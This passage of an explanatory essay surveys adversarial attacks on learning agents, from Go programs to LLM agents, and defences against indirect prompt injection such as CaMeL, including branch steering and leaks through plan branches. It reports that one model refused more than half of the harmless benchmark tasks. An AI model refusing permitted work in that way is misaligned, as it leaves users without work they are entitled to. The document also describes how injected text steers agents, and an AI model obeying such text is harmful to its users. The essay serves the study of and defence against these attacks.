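- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games against it after less than 5% of the defender's training.
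- They also replaced the type of neural network that KataGo uses, and the replacement had the same weakness.

Most of the successful attacks exploited groups of stones that form a loop. Both players can see the whole position, and a human can explain to a novice how to respond. The programs lack a good way to use this information, and removing some of it would not give them one.

Studies of other games report similar trouble with retraining. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), victims retrained against three adversarial agents never settled on a good policy and got worse at their normal task. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) suggests having the victim switch among several policies, which helped somewhat when the attacker had access to only a third of them.

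A learner can also try to infer the true state from a manipulated observation. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) consider an adversary who can distort each observation by a limited amount. Their agent keeps a probability distribution over the true states that could have produced what it sees. They train it to maximise its reward while reducing the difference between its results with and without the distortion. They report better results than earlier defences on several standard benchmarks, and argue that training for the worst case makes an agent too cautious when no adversary is present. Their method requires knowing roughly how far the adversary can distort observations.

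The learner in *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) predicts its adversary's actions from past moves. It counts how often the adversary has taken each action in each state, and adds a small starting count to each. If the starting counts are 1 and the adversary has gone left six times out of eight, the estimated probability of left is (6 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.7. In a coin-collecting game, this learner clearly beat one that treated the adversary as part of the environment. But it needs to see the adversary's moves after they are made, and an opponent who knew about the counts could create a misleading record, as in the 1,000-round game.

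### Inputs that should not matter

The runner had a use for the blocker's position, so it lost a lot when that position was masked. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) studies inputs that a learner could ignore without losing any useful information. The adversary can only add a message to each of the learner's observations. The message depends only on the current state, which the learner already sees in full. It does not change the rewards or the environment's dynamics, and the adversary cannot see the learner's actions. The paper compares the message to a tag on content that a recommendation system learns from, or an electronic billboard in the background of a self-driving car's camera images.

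They prove that such messages have no effect on a learner that keeps a separate table entry for every combination of state and message. A given state always arrives with the same message, so changing the messages only relabels the entries. A neural network has no separate entries, so learning about one state also changes its behaviour in others, and an adversary can choose messages that make these changes harmful.

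Lu and colleagues trained the adversary by repeatedly letting new victims learn from scratch, then adjusting the messages based on how well they did. For the simplest task, balancing a pole on a cart, this took about 8.4 million victims and two hours of computing. Victims that learned alongside the trained adversary did far worse than victims that received random messages or only zeroes, probably because what they learned about the early part of each attempt interfered with what they learned about the later part.

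The adversary could also prepare a victim during training and control it afterwards. In one task, a robot arm that had learned to reach for a blue target reached instead for a point the adversary chose.

Dropping the channel would have prevented all this, since the victims that received only zeroes had in effect lost it and learned normally. But dropping it would also have removed the help that a friendly sender could have given. When Lu and colleagues trained the sender to assist, the victims learned faster than with zeroes.

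A victim sometimes learns on its own to ignore the channel. When the sender updated its messages during the victim's training, as in an earlier method, the messages did some harm at first, but the victim eventually ignored them. The more damaging adversary planned for each victim's entire training and kept its messages fixed throughout.

Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out inputs that an outsider could control. They admit that automatic methods may struggle to find these inputs. Each message is a function of the true state, so it contains relevant but redundant information.

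### What an opponent does out of sight

Ignoring information can also hurt an agent. *Deceptive Planning Exploiting Inattention Blindness* (Karabag, Milzman and Topcu, 2025) describes an agent that can use only some of its sensors and chooses those most likely to affect its decision. Its opponent knows which sensors it is using and acts outside their view.

In the main example, a defender moves left and right along the top row of an 11 × 11 grid. An attacker starts at the other end and tries to reach that row as far from the defender as possible. The defender loses one point for each square between them when the attacker arrives, discounted by 1% per turn. Each turn, the defender can read either the attacker's horizontal position or its vertical one, and either reading is right 70% of the time.

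The defender assumes that the attacker will play the equilibrium policy of the full-information game. Under that policy, the attacker moves sideways late, because the defender would have time to match an early move. The defender therefore spends most of the early turns checking how far up the grid the attacker has come.

| | Defender's average score |
|---|---|
| Sees everything | −0.894 |
| One sensor, attacker plays as expected | −0.958 |
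| One sensor, attacker exploits the defender's beliefs | −2.876 |

A defender that uses one sensor instead of seeing everything loses 0.064 when the attacker plays as expected. If the attacker instead moves sideways early, while the defender isn't checking, the defender loses a further 1.918, about thirty times as much. A designer who had tested the sensor rule only against the expected attacker would have seen only the smaller loss.

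Part of the damage comes from the defender's model of its opponent. When the defender does start to read the horizontal position, this model makes correct readings seem so unlikely that the defender treats them as noise. Even so, across 100 randomly generated games, the defender did better when it could use more sensors. An opponent that exploited the defender's beliefs gained something under every method of choosing sensors, but against a defender that saw everything, it could do no better than play its equilibrium policy.

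The attacker's position is the one thing this defender needs to know to deal with a competent opponent, just as the runner in You Shall Not Pass needed to know the blocker's position. The messages in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, by contrast, contained nothing the victim couldn't already see. Before removing an input, a designer therefore has to ask both whether an opponent controls it and whether the best action ever depends on it.

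### Text that an AI agent must read but not obey

Agents built on large language models face this problem whenever they read an email or a web page. The user wants the agent to use the information in the text, but an outsider may have written instructions into it, and the agent may follow them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Many defences let the model read outside text and act on it, but make the model less likely to obey instructions in that text. Developers train models to give outside text less authority, filter it, or mark where it begins and ends. *ORBIT* (2026) tests a stronger version, in which one model reads the untrusted material and writes a cleaned summary for another model that takes the actions. The second model still bases its decisions on the summary, so the protection depends on how well the first model cleans the material.

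Defences of this kind make successful attacks rarer but don't rule them out. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports on a public competition with 272,000 attempted attacks, in which all 13 leading models tested complied with some of them, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even at the lowest rate.

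CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead prevents the text from deciding which actions the agent can take. It builds on a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023, and works in three steps:

1. A "privileged" model sees the user's request, but no outside text, and writes a short program that carries it out.
2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs this plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a "quarantined" model with no access to tools reads the document and returns a value.
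3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it, and checks these labels against security policies before every action.

Suppose the user asks the agent to email a colleague a summary of some meeting notes. The plan is to find the notes, get a summary from the quarantined model and email it. Malicious text in the notes could make the summary false, but it couldn't add another email because the privileged model wrote the plan without seeing the notes. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection can only change the value of a variable. The agent fixes its policy in advance and uses the untrusted text only to fill in the details of planned actions.

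### How many tasks does isolation cost?

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) measured the downside on five models. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, so that a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised ones. The middle columns of the table give results for CaMeL inside each agent and for multi-CaMeL, an extension that also protects messages between agents.

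| Model | Harmless tasks completed, no CaMeL | CaMeL | Multi-CaMeL | Attacks that succeed, no CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 2.1% |

With CaMeL, at most 0.5% of attacks succeeded against any model, and with multi-CaMeL none did. In every attack that got past CaMeL, one agent included untrusted text in a message to another, which took the whole message as its instructions. Multi-CaMeL sends such text through a separate channel that the second agent's planner can't read.

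Claude Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused more than half of the harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed 91% without CaMeL and 84% with either version of CaMeL.

The two strongest models lose the least on this benchmark, and Peters-Gill and colleagues expect the loss to keep shrinking as models improve. They may be right, but the results on their other benchmark, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, fit that prediction less clearly. CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's completion rate there by only 5 points, from 87.5% to 82.1%, but lowered Claude Fable 5's by 21, from 88.4% to 67.0%. Each benchmark has about a hundred tasks, so most of these percentages are uncertain by six to ten points either way.

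Stronger models also gain less from the defence. On the office tasks, it lowered GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, although the attacks had never worked on that model. With Claude Fable 5, CaMeL reduced completed tasks by 15.5 in 100 and successful attacks by 1.5 in 100 attempts. If every run were under attack, the defence would be worthwhile only if a successful attack did at least as much harm as about ten completed tasks do good. If one run in a hundred were under attack, the harm would have to match the good done by about a thousand tasks. For GPT-4.1 the corresponding figures are about 1.1 and 113. An attack that empties a bank account could easily meet these thresholds, while one that spoils a restaurant booking would not. The calculation understates the risk to undefended models because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to their target, as a determined attacker's would.

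Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without security policies. *Kairos* (2026) enabled them and found that CaMeL completed about 40% of harmless AgentDojo tasks, roughly half as many as two looser defences. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for a defence that lets the agent choose each step after seeing the previous result. These figures are hard to reconcile with the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that CaMeL keeps task performance "comparable".

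### Planning without looking

Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined happened because the agent made its plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected can add a step, but a CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its plan. In several cases, a specialised agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for nearby ones. The coordinating agent's plan didn't cover this, so the agent continued with the wrong data. No adversary was involved, but the mistake resembles the line defender's, since the agent didn't check for something it had no reason to expect.

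How much a defence reduces task completion depends on how predictable the tasks are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences of various kinds on tasks less predictable than AgentDojo's. Under attack, an undefended model completed about half the tasks on either benchmark. Most of the defences still allowed more than half to be completed on AgentDojo, but on the less predictable tasks, every defence added to that model reduced its completion rate to well below the undefended rate.

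Planning is harder still when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the agent can't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) have the planner write responses to many possible screens beforehand. These plans average about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and each run leaves roughly half the plan unused. The resulting agent keeps at most 57% of the performance of the best unprotected models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

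An adversary can't add an action to the plan, but he can influence the quarantined model's reading of the screen, and so which of the prepared branches the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested defences that compare several readings of the same screen, and found ways around them. Adding branches lets a plan handle more situations, but also gives the adversary more branches to steer the agent towards. An updateless agent faces the same trade-off when she decides how far her actions should depend on each fact.

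Branches can also leak information. Suppose a plan replies "yes" if a private note mentions an illness and "no" otherwise. Both words come from the trusted plan, so a system that tracks only where values come from will label neither private, even though the reply reveals whether the note mentions an illness. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows formally that such labels are not enough for some plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies and that their own version inherits the flaw.
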